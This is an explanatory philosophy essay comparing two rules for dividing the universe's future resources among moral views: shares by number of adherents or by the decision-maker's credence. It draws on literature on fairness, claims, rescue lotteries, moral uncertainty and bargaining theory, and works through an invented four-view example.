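# Dividing future resources among moral views: by number of adherents or by credence

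## What is being divided, and the two rules for dividing it

People disagree about what the long-term future should contain. One proposal is to divide the resources that humanity and its successors come to control among different moral views, and to use each share according to the view it is assigned to. These resources would mostly be matter, energy and computing capacity in space. A moral view, or value system, is a set of judgements about what is worth bringing about, whether a person holds it or a philosopher states it as a theory.

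Two rules could set the size of the shares. Under the headcount rule, a view's share equals the fraction of people who hold it. Under the credence rule, its share equals the probability that the decision-maker gives to its being correct. The decision-maker is whoever settles the division, whether a person, an institution or a machine acting for others. The rules can give the same view very different shares, because the decision-maker may think a view with billions of adherents is almost certainly false.

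### Why divide the future at all

Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia* puts the number of galaxies in the affectable universe, the region that a civilisation starting from Earth could still influence, at 20 billion. Almost none of this region has an owner. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that the vast majority of future resources are in outer space, even counting only the Solar System, and that existing territorial and property arrangements therefore offer no stable framework for them.

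People would not need to divide future resources if they eventually agreed on how to use them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that they will. People with very different outlooks agree today on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these goods help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter can both campaign for better hospitals. With vastly more technological power, the first may aim for an undifferentiated state of bliss that contains few preferences to satisfy. The essay also points out that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their agreement today is poor evidence that they would still agree after much more of it.

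Others expect very capable AI advisers to bring people's moral views closer by correcting factual mistakes and bad reasoning. Forethought gives this argument some weight, but replies that people who reflect from different starting points and by different methods can reach different conclusions without making any mistake. All of this is armchair prediction. Still, the case for dividing resources assumes only that serious disagreement will remain when somebody allocates them.

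Division also looks attractive because views differ in how much they need. Let r be the fraction of all resources devoted to a view, and let V(r) be how good the result is by that view's own standard, on a scale where V(1) = 1. On a linear view, V(r) = r, so doubling the resources always doubles the value. On a satiable view, V(r) is already close to 1 when r is tiny. The usual example of a linear view is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing across everyone who ever lives, so one more galaxy of happy people is as large a gain as the one before. Forethought calculates that, on a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of the value available.

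A view is satiable only if it puts a fairly low ceiling on the value that humanity itself contributes. If a view instead puts the ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, then anything humanity adds is a tiny increment. Over so small a range, the value curve is nearly a straight line, even if it eventually flattens. Forethought concludes that such a view is linear for practical purposes.

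A lopsided division can nearly satisfy both a satiable view and a linear one. Bostrom and Shulman compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to "super-beneficiaries" (digital minds with much stronger interests than ours), or giving 99.99% to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. From an ordinary human standpoint, they suggest, it may be more than 90% as desirable as the first, because such a civilisation would be so rich. The 90% figure is their guess, not a measurement.

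The essay *Stratified Utopia* reaches a similar conclusion by introspection. Its author imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger, or a tenth of the size, and notices that the part of them that likes weekend parties does not care. The author admits that this may be unreliable, since people think about "the universe" in the abstract and might want more of it if someone offered them some.

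### What it means for a view to have a share

A moral view cannot own resources, so someone has to spend each view's share as that view recommends. Under a headcount rule, the people who hold the view, or trustees acting for them, are the natural candidates. Under a credence rule, the decision-maker could spend every share alone.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe the second arrangement for one person's money. Jane is giving her money away and is torn between two moral theories. One implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, the other that she should support soup kitchens nearby. Intuitively, they think she should split the money according to her credences. They generalise this into a principle, Proportionality: someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends.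 The credence rule applies this principle to galaxies. They make the principle precise by modelling each theory as an economic agent that starts out owning its portion of the resources and may spend it freely.

The paper notes that Jane's case is easy because soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming. Uses of galaxies millions of light years apart would mostly not affect each other either. But some views concern what happens everywhere, including inside other people's shares, and here a literal split can go badly wrong. In another of the paper's cases, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which opposes bringing new people into existence. Half her money pays for a fertility programme and half for contraception, and the two cancel out. By both theories, it would have been better to spend all of it on malaria nets. The paper therefore treats proportional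 shares as a starting point from which the theories' representatives can bargain, and such trades can change the final outcome a good deal.

Some things cannot be split. One example, from the author's reply to a reader of *Stratified Utopia*, is a contested holy site, where some believers would mourn if a temple were never rebuilt and others would mourn the loss of the mosque that stands there. Choices between acting and refraining can't be split either. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine someone with 10% credence in a theory on which he should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. He must either push the man or not. Both the headcount rule and the credence rule therefore apply to things that can be divided, such as energy, matter and computing time.

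### The two formulas

Number the moral views 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let N be the number of beings on the register, meaning the list of those who count for the purpose, and let nᵢ be the number of them who hold view i. The headcount rule is

share of view i = nᵢ / N

Credence is a probability, from 0 to 1, that someone gives to a moral view's being correct. Let cᵢ be the decision-maker's credence in view i. The credence rule is

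share of view i = cᵢ

Under both rules the shares add up to 1, provided that everyone on the register holds exactly one view and the decision-maker's credences cover all the possibilities. The first condition is a simplification, because most people hold several values to different degrees. A careful census would have to count someone torn between two views as half an adherent of each.

Both rules give each moral view a fraction of future resources, but for different reasons. Under the headcount rule, each person has a claim to some part of the future, and a view receives a share because people with claims hold it. The credence rule treats the views as hypotheses, and an agent who does not know which one is correct spreads resources across them, much as an investor spreads money across companies.

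These two situations have separate literatures, which Barrett and Schmidt (2024) try to connect in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*. Public reason liberalism, a school in political philosophy, is about which laws a government may enforce when reasonable people disagree about morality. Its proponents hold that a law must be justifiable to every reasonable person. Moral uncertainty theory is about what an individual should do when she does not know what morality requires. Neither literature is mainly about dividing galaxies, but the contrast between them applies there too.

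The two rules differ most clearly in what changes a view's share. If a million more people with a given view are born, its headcount share rises, though nobody has learned anything about whether the view is true. If the decision-maker comes across a good argument against the view, its credence share falls, even if no adherent has changed her mind. If the decision-maker becomes certain that one view is correct, that view gets everything under the credence rule, while the headcount shares do not change.

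The credence rule must also specify whose credence counts. Decision-makers with different moral opinions would divide the same universe differently, whereas honest officials counting adherents from the same register would reach the same total. Barrett and Schmidt report that moral uncertainty theorists disagree about whether an agent's actual credences matter or only the credences it would be rational to have. On the second approach, a high credence in a deeply racist view might be ruled out as irrational.

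Barrett and Schmidt also mention a way to bring the two rules together, which is to treat a whole society as a single agent whose credence in a view is the share of the population that holds it. If 8% of people hold a view, the society has 8% credence in it, and the formulas give the same number. They leave this proposal undeveloped because it raises the problems of how to combine individual beliefs and whose beliefs to include. The proposal would also need an argument that the proportion of people who believe something is a good estimate of the chance that it is true.

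### Four views and a 60% gap

An invented case makes the difference concrete. In the four-view example there are 10 billion people and four moral views:

- a traditional religious view, on which the future should honour God in the way the tradition teaches;
- a common-sense welfare view, on which people should have long, free and comfortable lives;
- a nature-centred view, on which wild living things and landscapes matter for their own sake;
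- total utilitarianism.

All the figures below are made up, including the decision-maker's credences. They are not estimates of what anyone believes or ought to believe.

| Moral view | People who hold it | Share by headcount | Share by credence | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional religious | 5.5 billion | 55% | 5% | −50 |
| Common-sense welfare | 3.5 billion | 35% | 25% | −10 |
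| Nature-centred | 0.8 billion | 8% | 20% | +12 |
| Total utilitarianism | 0.2 billion | 2% | 50% | +48 |

A single number can measure how far apart the two divisions are. The gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

gap = ½ × Σ |nᵢ/N − cᵢ|

The sum is halved because every unit of resources that one view loses goes to another, so the plain sum counts it twice. In the example the gap is ½ × (50 + 10 + 12 + 48) = ½ × 120 = 60%. The gap is 0 when the two rules agree exactly, and 100% when the decision-maker gives no credence to any view that has adherents.

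Switching from division by adherents to division by credence moves 60% of all resources from some views to others. If the resources are 20 billion interchangeable galaxies, that is 12 billion galaxies. The religious view drops from 11 billion galaxies to 1 billion, while total utilitarianism rises from 400 million to 10 billion. The combined share of the two popular views falls from 90% to 30%.

The gap is a difference in resources, and adherents of different views may value those resources differently. If the religious view is satiable, its adherents may find a billion galaxies about as good as eleven billion, but if total utilitarianism is linear in resources, its adherents care about every one of the 9.6 billion they gain or lose.

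Both rules are forms of proportional division, and it is easy to confuse them with rules on which one view takes everything. Under majority rule the 55% who hold the religious view would decide how to use all the resources, and could, as Forethought warns, ban things that minorities value highly. Backing the single most probable view, which philosophers call My Favorite Theory, would hand the whole universe to total utilitarianism, the view with 50% credence. (Various intermediate rules also exist, such as a guaranteed minimum for every view or a mixture of the two formulas.)

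The theory that My Favorite Theory selects can depend on how one lists the theories. Barrett and Schmidt illustrate this with an agent who has 60% credence in consequentialism, 30% in Kantianism and 10% in virtue ethics. The rule selects consequentialism. If consequentialism is instead listed as three versions with 20% credence each, the rule selects Kantianism, although the agent's opinions have not changed. Proportional division avoids this problem because the three versions together still receive 60% of the resources.

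Another rule, maximizing expected choice-worthiness, also uses credences but usually does not divide the resources. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe it as the most popular procedure in the literature on moral uncertainty. It scores each option by how strongly each theory favours it, weights the scores by credence, and picks the option with the highest total. They apply it to Jane. Suppose she has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is five times as choice-worthy as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If she spends d% of her money on deworming, the expected score is 260 + 0.8d. This is highest when d is 100, so the soup kitchens get nothing, whereas the credence rule would give them 40%.

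## The case for shares by number of people

The main argument for the headcount rule is that everyone has an equal claim to direct the future's resources. Its defenders need not think that a popular view is more likely to be true.

### Equal claims to the future

The philosopher John Broome set out an influential theory of claims in his 1990 paper *Fairness*. He defines a claim as a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. If Romeo borrowed $20 from Abram, he owes it to Abram to pay him back. A talented inventor might do more good with the $20, which is a reason to give it to her, but she has no claim to it. According to Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* (2017), Broome thinks a distributor has separate duties to satisfy people's claims and to satisfy them in proportion to their strength, and only the second is a duty of fairness.

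Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, writes this duty as a formula. Let sₐ be the strength of person a's claim to something divisible, and let N people have claims to it. Then

share of person a = sₐ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

In an example from *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024), Anna worked one day a week and Beta worked three on a joint project now worth 20. Beta's claim is three times as strong, so Anna should get 5 and Beta 15.

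Suppose instead that all N people have equally strong claims to the future, of strength s. Each person's share is then s / (N × s) = 1/N. If nᵢ of them want their shares used as view i recommends, that view gets nᵢ/N, which is the headcount rule. Because s cancels out, nobody has to measure it. This helps with an objection from Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, who doubt that anyone can work out how much stronger a claim to a medicine is when it would save an arm rather than just a finger. Sharadin replies that the formula needs only the ratio between claims, and between equal claims the ratio is 1.

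People's claims to distant galaxies may be equal. Broome lists needs, rights and debts of gratitude among the sources of claims, and none of these obviously favours one person over another in this case. Nobody built the galaxies or promised them to anybody. But a sceptic could reply that if nobody has done anything to earn a galaxy, perhaps nobody has a claim to one. Piller points out that a need often creates no claim. Someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped, but on hardly anyone else.

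The defender's best reply is that a decision-maker who allocates all the galaxies owes something to everyone else. Nobody controls the galaxies, and anyone's descendants might reach some of them, but allocating them all ends that possibility for everyone else. In Wintein and Heilmann's scheme, a group can have a claim to the whole of something, while each member has a "notional" claim to a part whose size depends on the other members' claims. Humanity together would have a claim to the affectable universe, and each person a notional claim to part of it. The group claim also avoids an odd result of Broome's theory. He holds that fairness only concerns how people do relative to each other, so leaving every galaxy unused would be perfectly fair. Wintein and Heilmann think that withholding what a group is owed is unfair as well.

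It is less clear what people have claims to. Piller raises this problem about scarce medicine. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, young patients have stronger claims than old ones, but if they only have a claim to treatment, age makes no difference. If each person has a claim to a long and comfortable life, a tiny fraction of the galaxies would satisfy all 10 billion claims in the four-view example. On Wintein and Heilmann's account, giving someone more than she has a claim to does not satisfy her claim any further, so these claims would not settle how to use the remaining galaxies. The headcount rule therefore needs a stronger premise, that people have equal claims to direct the use of all the galaxies.

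### What carries over from rescue cases

Philosophers have argued for about fifty years over the related problem of whom to save when one cannot save everyone. In the version that Walden (2014) discusses in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, three people are on one island and two are on another. A rescuer has time to reach only one island, and everyone on the other will die. She could go straight to the three. She could toss a coin, which gives everyone a 1/2 chance. Or she could draw one person's name at random and rescue everyone on that person's island, which gives the three a 3/5 chance and the two a 2/5 chance.

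Each procedure has a counterpart for dividing resources among views:

| Rescue procedure | Counterpart for moral views | Traditional religious | Common-sense welfare | Nature-centred | Total utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | Most popular view gets everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Toss a coin between islands | Every view gets the same share | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
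| Draw one person's name | Headcount rule | 55% | 35% | 8% | 2% |

John Taurek, whose 1977 paper is the starting point of this literature, said he would toss a coin. He thought a rescuer has an obligation to each individual, and should give everyone an equal chance of being saved, as high as possible. Frances Kamm objects that tossing a coin between one person and any number of others treats the extra people as if they were not there. Her objection also applies to giving every view the same share. A view with one adherent would get as much as a view with billions, and a sect could double its share by splitting in two. Jens Timmermann defends the draw of names because it makes each person's presence count.

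In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving one person on one island and five on another, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. On his view, having companions on the island does not strengthen anyone's claim. So a defender of the headcount rule cannot derive the rule from his argument just by comparing moral views to islands.

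The comparison is imperfect, though, because nobody can divide a rescue. If the five castaways shared 100 ration packs equally, each would get 20, so the larger island would get 60 and the smaller one 40. Equal treatment of individuals and proportional treatment of groups would then give the same answer, and Taurek and Timmermann would have no reason to disagree. *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (Hirose 2007) criticises weighted lotteries on the ground that a rescuer should distribute the good of being saved and not the chance of it. With galaxies, the decision-maker can distribute the good itself. Total utilitarians in the four-view example would get 400 million galaxies for certain, instead of a 2% chance of getting every galaxy.

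Walden defends saving the larger group on different grounds. The rescuer doesn't know who landed where, so from her point of view every castaway had a 3/5 chance of being on the larger island. He argues that saving the larger group is therefore as fair as any other lottery. Someone might defend giving everything to the most popular view in the same way, since people acquire their moral views partly by accident of birth. But Broome recommends lotteries only as a substitute for division when a good can't be divided. Future resources can be divided, so minorities could fairly complain about losing an unnecessary lottery.

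The rescue problem comes back in one way. Saving one castaway on an island also saves the others, because they share the boat, and adherents of a moral view can share its successes in the same way. A religious person who cares about how the whole universe is used is glad about all of the 55% that goes to her view, whereas a total utilitarian has only 2% to be glad about. If each person has an equal claim to see her own view realised, the headcount rule treats these two people very unequally, and Broome's principle favours 25% for each view. A defender of the rule would then have to rely on Kamm's objection or on the good of pleasing more people. If each person's claim is instead to direct an equal amount of resources, the rule treats the two alike. The case for the headcount rule depends heavily on this second reading of the claims.

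### The argument from self-restraint

Another argument is that whoever divides the resources should not favor their own moral convictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that an AI able to shape the whole future should act on what humanity would want after learning and thinking more. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers building such an AI. The rest of us would want them to take everyone's wishes into account and not just build in their own creed, so other programmers should meet the same standard.

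The argument depends on what happens when other people follow the same rule. Al-Qaeda programmers who followed the rule "build in the correct moral view" would build in theirs, because they sincerely think it is correct. The credence rule has a milder version of this problem. In the four-view example, the decision-maker has credences of 5%, 25%, 20% and 50%, with the 20% on the nature-centred view. If a zealot who is certain of that view took her place, 80% of the resources would be allocated differently under the credence rule (½ × (5 + 25 + 80 + 50)), and none would be under the headcount rule.

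The AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2022) makes a later version of the argument in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago, and thinks it would be a similar tragedy if any modern society locked in its own. If AI developers do their job properly, he writes, it should not matter who does it. But he thinks that an immediate and binding vote of all humanity on the future would not realistically work, and wants developers instead to hand the question to some process that leaves room for moral growth. Self-restraint rules out imposing one's own view, but equal shares for the people alive today need a further argument.

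Critics of Yudkowsky's essay grant that they would want al-Qaeda's programmers to count everyone, but deny that this commits them to doing the same. They argue that because they know who they are and what they believe, they can consistently judge that humanity's values are better than al-Qaeda's, and that the values of some well-chosen group are better than humanity's. One critic suggested Nobel laureates in the sciences as that group.

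The critics are right about the logic. Wanting a fanatic to hold back does not commit anyone else to holding back, and he will not relent because a programmer elsewhere did. A defender could add that the fanatic's certainty feels the same to him as anyone else's does to them, so feeling certain is poor evidence of being right. This is a good reason to be less confident, but a less confident decision-maker would spread her credences more evenly rather than divide resources by number of adherents. The self-restraint argument is stronger with the moral premise that someone who takes control of what everyone has a claim to should act on reasons the others could accept. "My view is correct" is not such a reason. This premise supports the headcount rule, but it relies on the theory of equal claims, so the argument will persuade few people who reject that theory.

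Critics also say that a decent builder has nothing to gain from restraint, because her own values already give other people's wishes as much weight as she thinks they deserve. Soares partly agrees. He guesses that the future he would choose by his own values after reflection would differ little, if at all, from the one humanity would choose by its values, since he might well decide to consult everyone. If he is right, he gives up almost nothing by showing restraint, and he protects everyone else in case he is wrong about himself.

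A commenter on Soares's essay objects that no procedure for combining values is neutral, because whoever picks it relies on her own values. This applies to the headcount rule too, since someone must decide whether children and animals count and how to treat people with mixed opinions. But the decision-maker makes these choices once and in public, whereas under the credence rule her opinion of every view affects the result.

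### Peace and checkable numbers

People can agree to a headcount without agreeing on which view is true, and this may help to keep the peace. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone was to avoid creating a motive to fight over the AI's goals. If the first group to build a powerful AI could impose its own view on the whole future, every other group would have a reason to race it or sabotage it. A fair lottery for control might not remove that reason. Piller remarks that two competing states might rather see a prestigious project go to neither of them than give each an equal chance of getting it. Dividing the resources gives every group something it could lose by fighting.

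It is less clear that peace requires division by numbers of people. A group deciding whether to fight will compare its offer with what it could expect to win, which depends on its power. Suppose a state has 5% of the world's people and a 40% chance of winning control of everything if it competes. If its leaders hold a linear view, competing is worth 0.4 to them and the headcount offer 0.05, so they will compete. If their view is satiable, a guaranteed 5% may be worth almost 1, and they will accept. The commenter on Soares's essay argues more generally that game-theoretic arguments for cooperation give too much weight to the preferences of the powerful. So the argument from peace works for strong groups with satiable views, but strong groups with linear views would want more than their numbers entitle them to. The defender can reply that one equal share per person is an obvious place to settle,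 and that a settlement based on power invites a new dispute whenever power shifts.

The headcount rule is also easier to check. A decision-maker who wants 90% of the universe for her own view could report a credence of 0.9 in it, and nobody could prove that she was lying. Rivals can repeat a count, and governments already know how to run censuses and elections. But the total population, N, is much easier to verify than the number of people who hold each moral view, nᵢ, because people may describe their views vaguely or say whatever brings their group more resources.

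### A share for each person or a pool for each view

This difficulty matters less in one version of the headcount rule than in the other. In the per-person version, everyone on the register gets 1/N of the resources to use freely, or two galaxies in the four-view example. In the pooled version, trustees for each view get nᵢ/N of the resources and must spend them as the view recommends. If people devote their whole share to their moral view, the two versions have the same result.

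The two versions give different results if people would spend some of their shares on themselves. Let fᵢ be the fraction of their shares that adherents of view i would devote to that view. In the per-person version, view i gets fᵢ × nᵢ/N of all resources. Suppose, for illustration, that total utilitarians would give 90% of their shares to their view and everyone else would give 10%. The four views would then get 5.5%, 3.5%, 0.8% and 1.8% of all resources, and the other 88.4% would go to private uses. Total utilitarianism would get about 16% of the resources spent on moral aims (1.8 out of 11.6), although only 2% of people hold it.

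Nobody knows what these fractions would be. Another comment on Soares's essay suggests that people's non-moral preferences are mostly about their own lives, not about how matter across the universe is used. Someone with such preferences could live in luxury on a small part of one galaxy and have nearly everything left over for moral aims, but someone who wants to own more than her neighbours might never have anything left over.

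Broome's theory fits the per-person version better, because a claim is a duty owed to a person. A religious woman might rather give her galaxies to her grandchildren than use them for worship. In the pooled version, trustees would use her share for worship anyway, and she could reasonably object that the share was hers and not her religion's. Wintein and Heilmann do allow groups to have claims, but Anna and Beta have a joint claim because they made something together. Most people who share a moral view have never met, so their claim as a group seems to be only the sum of their individual claims.

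A defender of pooling could reply that the original question was what the long-term future should contain, which a wish for a bigger house doesn't answer. Pooling also prevents free-riding. If a nature-lover expects others to provide enough wilderness, she may use her own share for herself, and the others may do the same. Under the per-person version, like-minded people can still pool their shares by contract, but they have to organise it.

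The pooled version has to sort people into views, which is awkward when people hold several. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, defend the principle that every claimant in a rescue lottery should have equal influence on the outcome, and examine cases in which one person belongs to several groups. One of their cases translates easily into moral views. Six people each direct 1/6 of the resources. Four of them each support three of the views A, B, C and D, and each of these views has three supporters. The other two people support only view E. If the four divide their influence evenly among the views they support, A, B, C and D get 1/6 each, while E gets 2/6. Everyone has equal influence, but the shares don't follow the number of supporters, since E has two supporters and gets twice as much as each view with three. The per-person version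 avoids the problem, because nobody has to decide which views a person holds before she directs her share.

### Truth, stakes and beings without views

The most obvious objection is that the number of people who hold a view is no evidence that it is true. Defenders can accept this, because a person's claim to a good does not depend on what they will do with it. Romeo must repay Abram even if Abram will waste the money. But Broome would abandon the fair procedure in rescue cases when enough good is at stake, and a decision-maker who thinks that the popular views are mistaken could similarly say that division by credence is less fair but better. Defenders can reply that people with very different moral views agree that it is better to save five lives than one, but disagree about what makes one use of a galaxy better than another. The decision-maker could therefore override fairness here only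 by relying on her own moral opinions. This reply is less convincing when adherents of a popular view would use their share to hurt someone.

Others object that people have different amounts at stake, since someone with a linear view loses far more from a smaller share than someone with a satiable one. Broome's formula can allow for this because it gives stronger claims larger shares. If total utilitarians' claims were ten times as strong as everyone else's, their view would get 2 / (2 + 9.8), or about 17%, instead of 2%. But a larger benefit does not always mean a stronger claim. Piller notes that a happy and contented patient has no stronger claim to treatment than a less happy one, although he might seem to have more to gain from surviving. It would also be hard to check how much anyone has at stake, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. A defender can leave differences in stakes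 to moral trade, in which adherents of a satiable view swap galaxies they barely need for something they value more.

Finally, some beings have claims but no moral views. Piller says that children have a claim to their parents' attention, and they have it long before they have any opinion about the long-term future. If two billion young children join the four-view example, the register grows to 12 billion beings, the religious view's share falls from 55% to about 46%, and about 17% of the resources belong to no view. Trustees of the pooled shares could divide this remainder among the four views in proportion to their size, but that would restore the original shares, and the children would count for nothing. In the per-person version, a guardian could hold each child's share until the child is old enough to decide how to use it.

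## The case for shares by credence

The credence rule starts from a decision-maker who wants to use resources well but does not know which moral view is correct, whereas the headcount rule starts from what people are owed. Defenders of the credence rule think she should not devote all the resources to the view she considers most likely.

### Splitting a fortune

The argument begins with a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Torn Up, in which Jane is torn between funding deworming pills and soup kitchens. They believe that many people share their intuition that she should split her money. They also cite Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who promised to give away billions of dollars. It split money among several "worldviews". This only loosely resembles the credence rule, because the worldviews mixed moral opinions with factual ones and Open Philanthropy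 did not explain its reasoning precisely.

A preference for splitting resources can also be a mistake. Lloyd reports in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that investors whose provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. In some experiments, people who are unsure only about facts also spread their resources in proportion to the probabilities. This usually does worse than putting everything on the most likely outcome. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone puts 60% of her chips on heads and 40% on tails. On average, 52% of her chips are on the winning side (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if she puts them all on heads.

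Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral cases survives reflection much better than any such intuition about factual cases, and that moral uncertainty differs from factual uncertainty. One philosopher's intuitions are weak evidence, so the case for dividing resources by credence depends mostly on whether the two kinds of uncertainty really differ.

### Theories as owners

Lloyd builds the intuition into a theory. His main example is an investment banker who gives away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that puts global health first and 40% in one that puts future generations first. Lloyd asks her to imagine an owner for each theory who is certain it is true. One owner starts with 60% of the money and the other with 40%. They can spend it in any way the banker could, and they can trade and sign contracts with each other. The banker should do whatever the two owners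 would end up doing. In this case the owners have nothing to offer each other, so she gives 60% to health charities and 40% to charities that fight climate change.

The idea comes from economics. If the banker had unlimited money, she could give both causes more than they could use, and her uncertainty about which matters more would do no harm. The problem is therefore partly scarcity, which many societies handle with property and trade. The analogy suits galaxies fairly well, because their number is large but limited and on a linear view one more always adds value. But it does not show that owners should start with holdings proportional to credence, since people can trade from any starting distribution. Lloyd calls the proportional holding each owner's fair share, and he bases this on the intuition about charity.

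Contracts let the stakes affect the result even though they don't affect the starting shares. In another of Lloyd's cases, a decision-maker has 50% credence in each of two theories. She has 100 units of a resource to spend now, on goods D or E, and will have another 100 to spend later, on E or F. The two theories value the goods differently:

| Value of one unit | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
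| D (available now) | 10 | 1 |
| E (available now and later) | 2 | 2 |
| F (available later) | 1 | 10 |

If each owner spends her half on the best option available, the result is worth 750 by either theory. If they agree to buy only D now and only F later, it is worth 1,100 by either theory. A decision-maker who settled the two purchases separately would miss this agreement, which is a reason to divide future resources all at once.

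For resources that come in whole units, Lloyd proposes a separate lottery for each unit, in which each owner's chance of winning equals the credence in her theory. With 20 billion galaxies, the result would be almost the same as dividing them by credence. A view with 50% credence would get about 10 billion, with a standard deviation of about 70,000. A single lottery for everything would give that view a 50% chance of getting nothing.

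An owner's holdings last only as long as the decision-maker's credence does. If she loses confidence in a theory after its owner has signed a contract for the future, Lloyd thinks the contract should lose force accordingly. He thinks she should act as if she had always had her present credences, because otherwise the "dead hand" of her past opinions would govern her. This seems sensible for one person's charity but awkward for a project that might take billions of years. A view could lose its share halfway, after its trustees had made plans that depended on keeping it. A decision-maker who wanted stable shares would have to fix her credences on some date and keep following them even if she changed her mind.

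Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, a paper for the Happier Lives Institute, reaches a similar position by thinking about everyday bargaining. Plant divides a person into sub-agents, each committed to one moral theory, and gives each a share of the person's money and time in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. In one example, a person has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, which prioritizes preventing human extinction. She has 40% credence in a view that morality is about making people happy, not creating happy people, which prioritizes relieving poverty. Her sub-agents have nothing to trade, so she splits the money between the two causes.

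Plant also considers someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away a large part of what they have. She would give away roughly 10%, perhaps a bit more. He finds this much more palatable than her giving away all her spare money because of a view in which she has only 10% credence.

Dividing resources by credence also gives the decision-maker a reason to think harder first. Lloyd imagines an infallible oracle who, for a fee, will tell her which of two theories is true. Each owner is sure the oracle will name her theory, so both would contribute to the fee. Plant is less confident that his own version can explain why moral study is worthwhile. If a person with credences of 40% and 60% expects study to leave her at 50% each, the sub-agent for the 60% theory would lose resources and so will oppose it. His example is odd, though, because someone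 who expects to end up at 50% arguably should already be at 50%.

### Credences as bargaining weights

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, also treat moral theories as bargainers, but their bargainers do not own anything. They negotiate over the whole outcome, and the credence in a theory sets how much weight its bargainer has. The rule for finding the settlement comes from the mathematician John Nash, who devised it for negotiations between people. Let uᵢ(a) be the value of option a according to theory i, let dᵢ be the value, according to the same theory, of what happens if the talks fail, and let cᵢ be the decision-maker's credence in the theory. She should choose the option that maximizes

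(u₁(a) − d₁)^c₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^c₂ × …

Suppose two views with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 bargain over resources, and each gets nothing if they don't agree. If both value resources linearly and the first gets a fraction h, the product is h^0.6 × (1 − h)^0.4, which is greatest when h = 0.6. This is the same split the credence rule gives.

The answers differ if the first view has diminishing returns. If it values its share at √h, the product is h^0.3 × (1 − h)^0.4, which is greatest when h = 3/7, or about 43%. The view that the decision-maker thinks more probable gets the smaller share only because it is easier to satisfy. In Lloyd's version, failed talks lead to a lottery for control of everything, and the more probable view gets about half instead of 60%. In these models a view with diminishing returns is also averse to risk, so its bargainer accepts a poor deal rather than risk getting nothing.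 Lloyd sees no reason why shares should depend on risk aversion.

A defender of the weights could say that resources should go where they make more difference. That may be right, but it is an argument for considering the stakes, which the credence rule is designed to leave out when setting the shares.

The result also depends on what happens if bargaining fails, and no fact settles that, because moral theories do not really negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whatever assumption leads to sensible verdicts overall. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead make proportional shares the fallback for every bargain. In a 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below one version of maximizing expected choice-worthiness. In the published version, they call it an open question which is better.

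### When the stakes override credence

Expected choice-worthiness depends on stakes as well as credences, so when a decision-maker maximizes it, a theory she thinks improbable can determine what she does. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that this happens systematically in decisions that affect how many people will ever live.

Greaves and Ord compare the total view, which ranks outcomes as total utilitarianism does, with a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. In their example, the present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to cut the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. They assume that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion new people per century, or 70 trillion future people in total. On the total view, the expected gain is worth 700 million lives and the sacrifice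 is equivalent to losing 7 million, so the gain is 100 times the loss. The person-affecting view counts only the loss. The total view therefore favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it, and it prevails if the decision-maker's credence in it is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting view.

Space settlement has a much lower threshold. Greaves and Ord imagine 100,000 settled planets, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To launch the project, people on Earth accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. The total view favours settlement 100 million times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it. The numbers are speculative, but settlement would still be favoured under any reasonable credences even if they were much less favourable.

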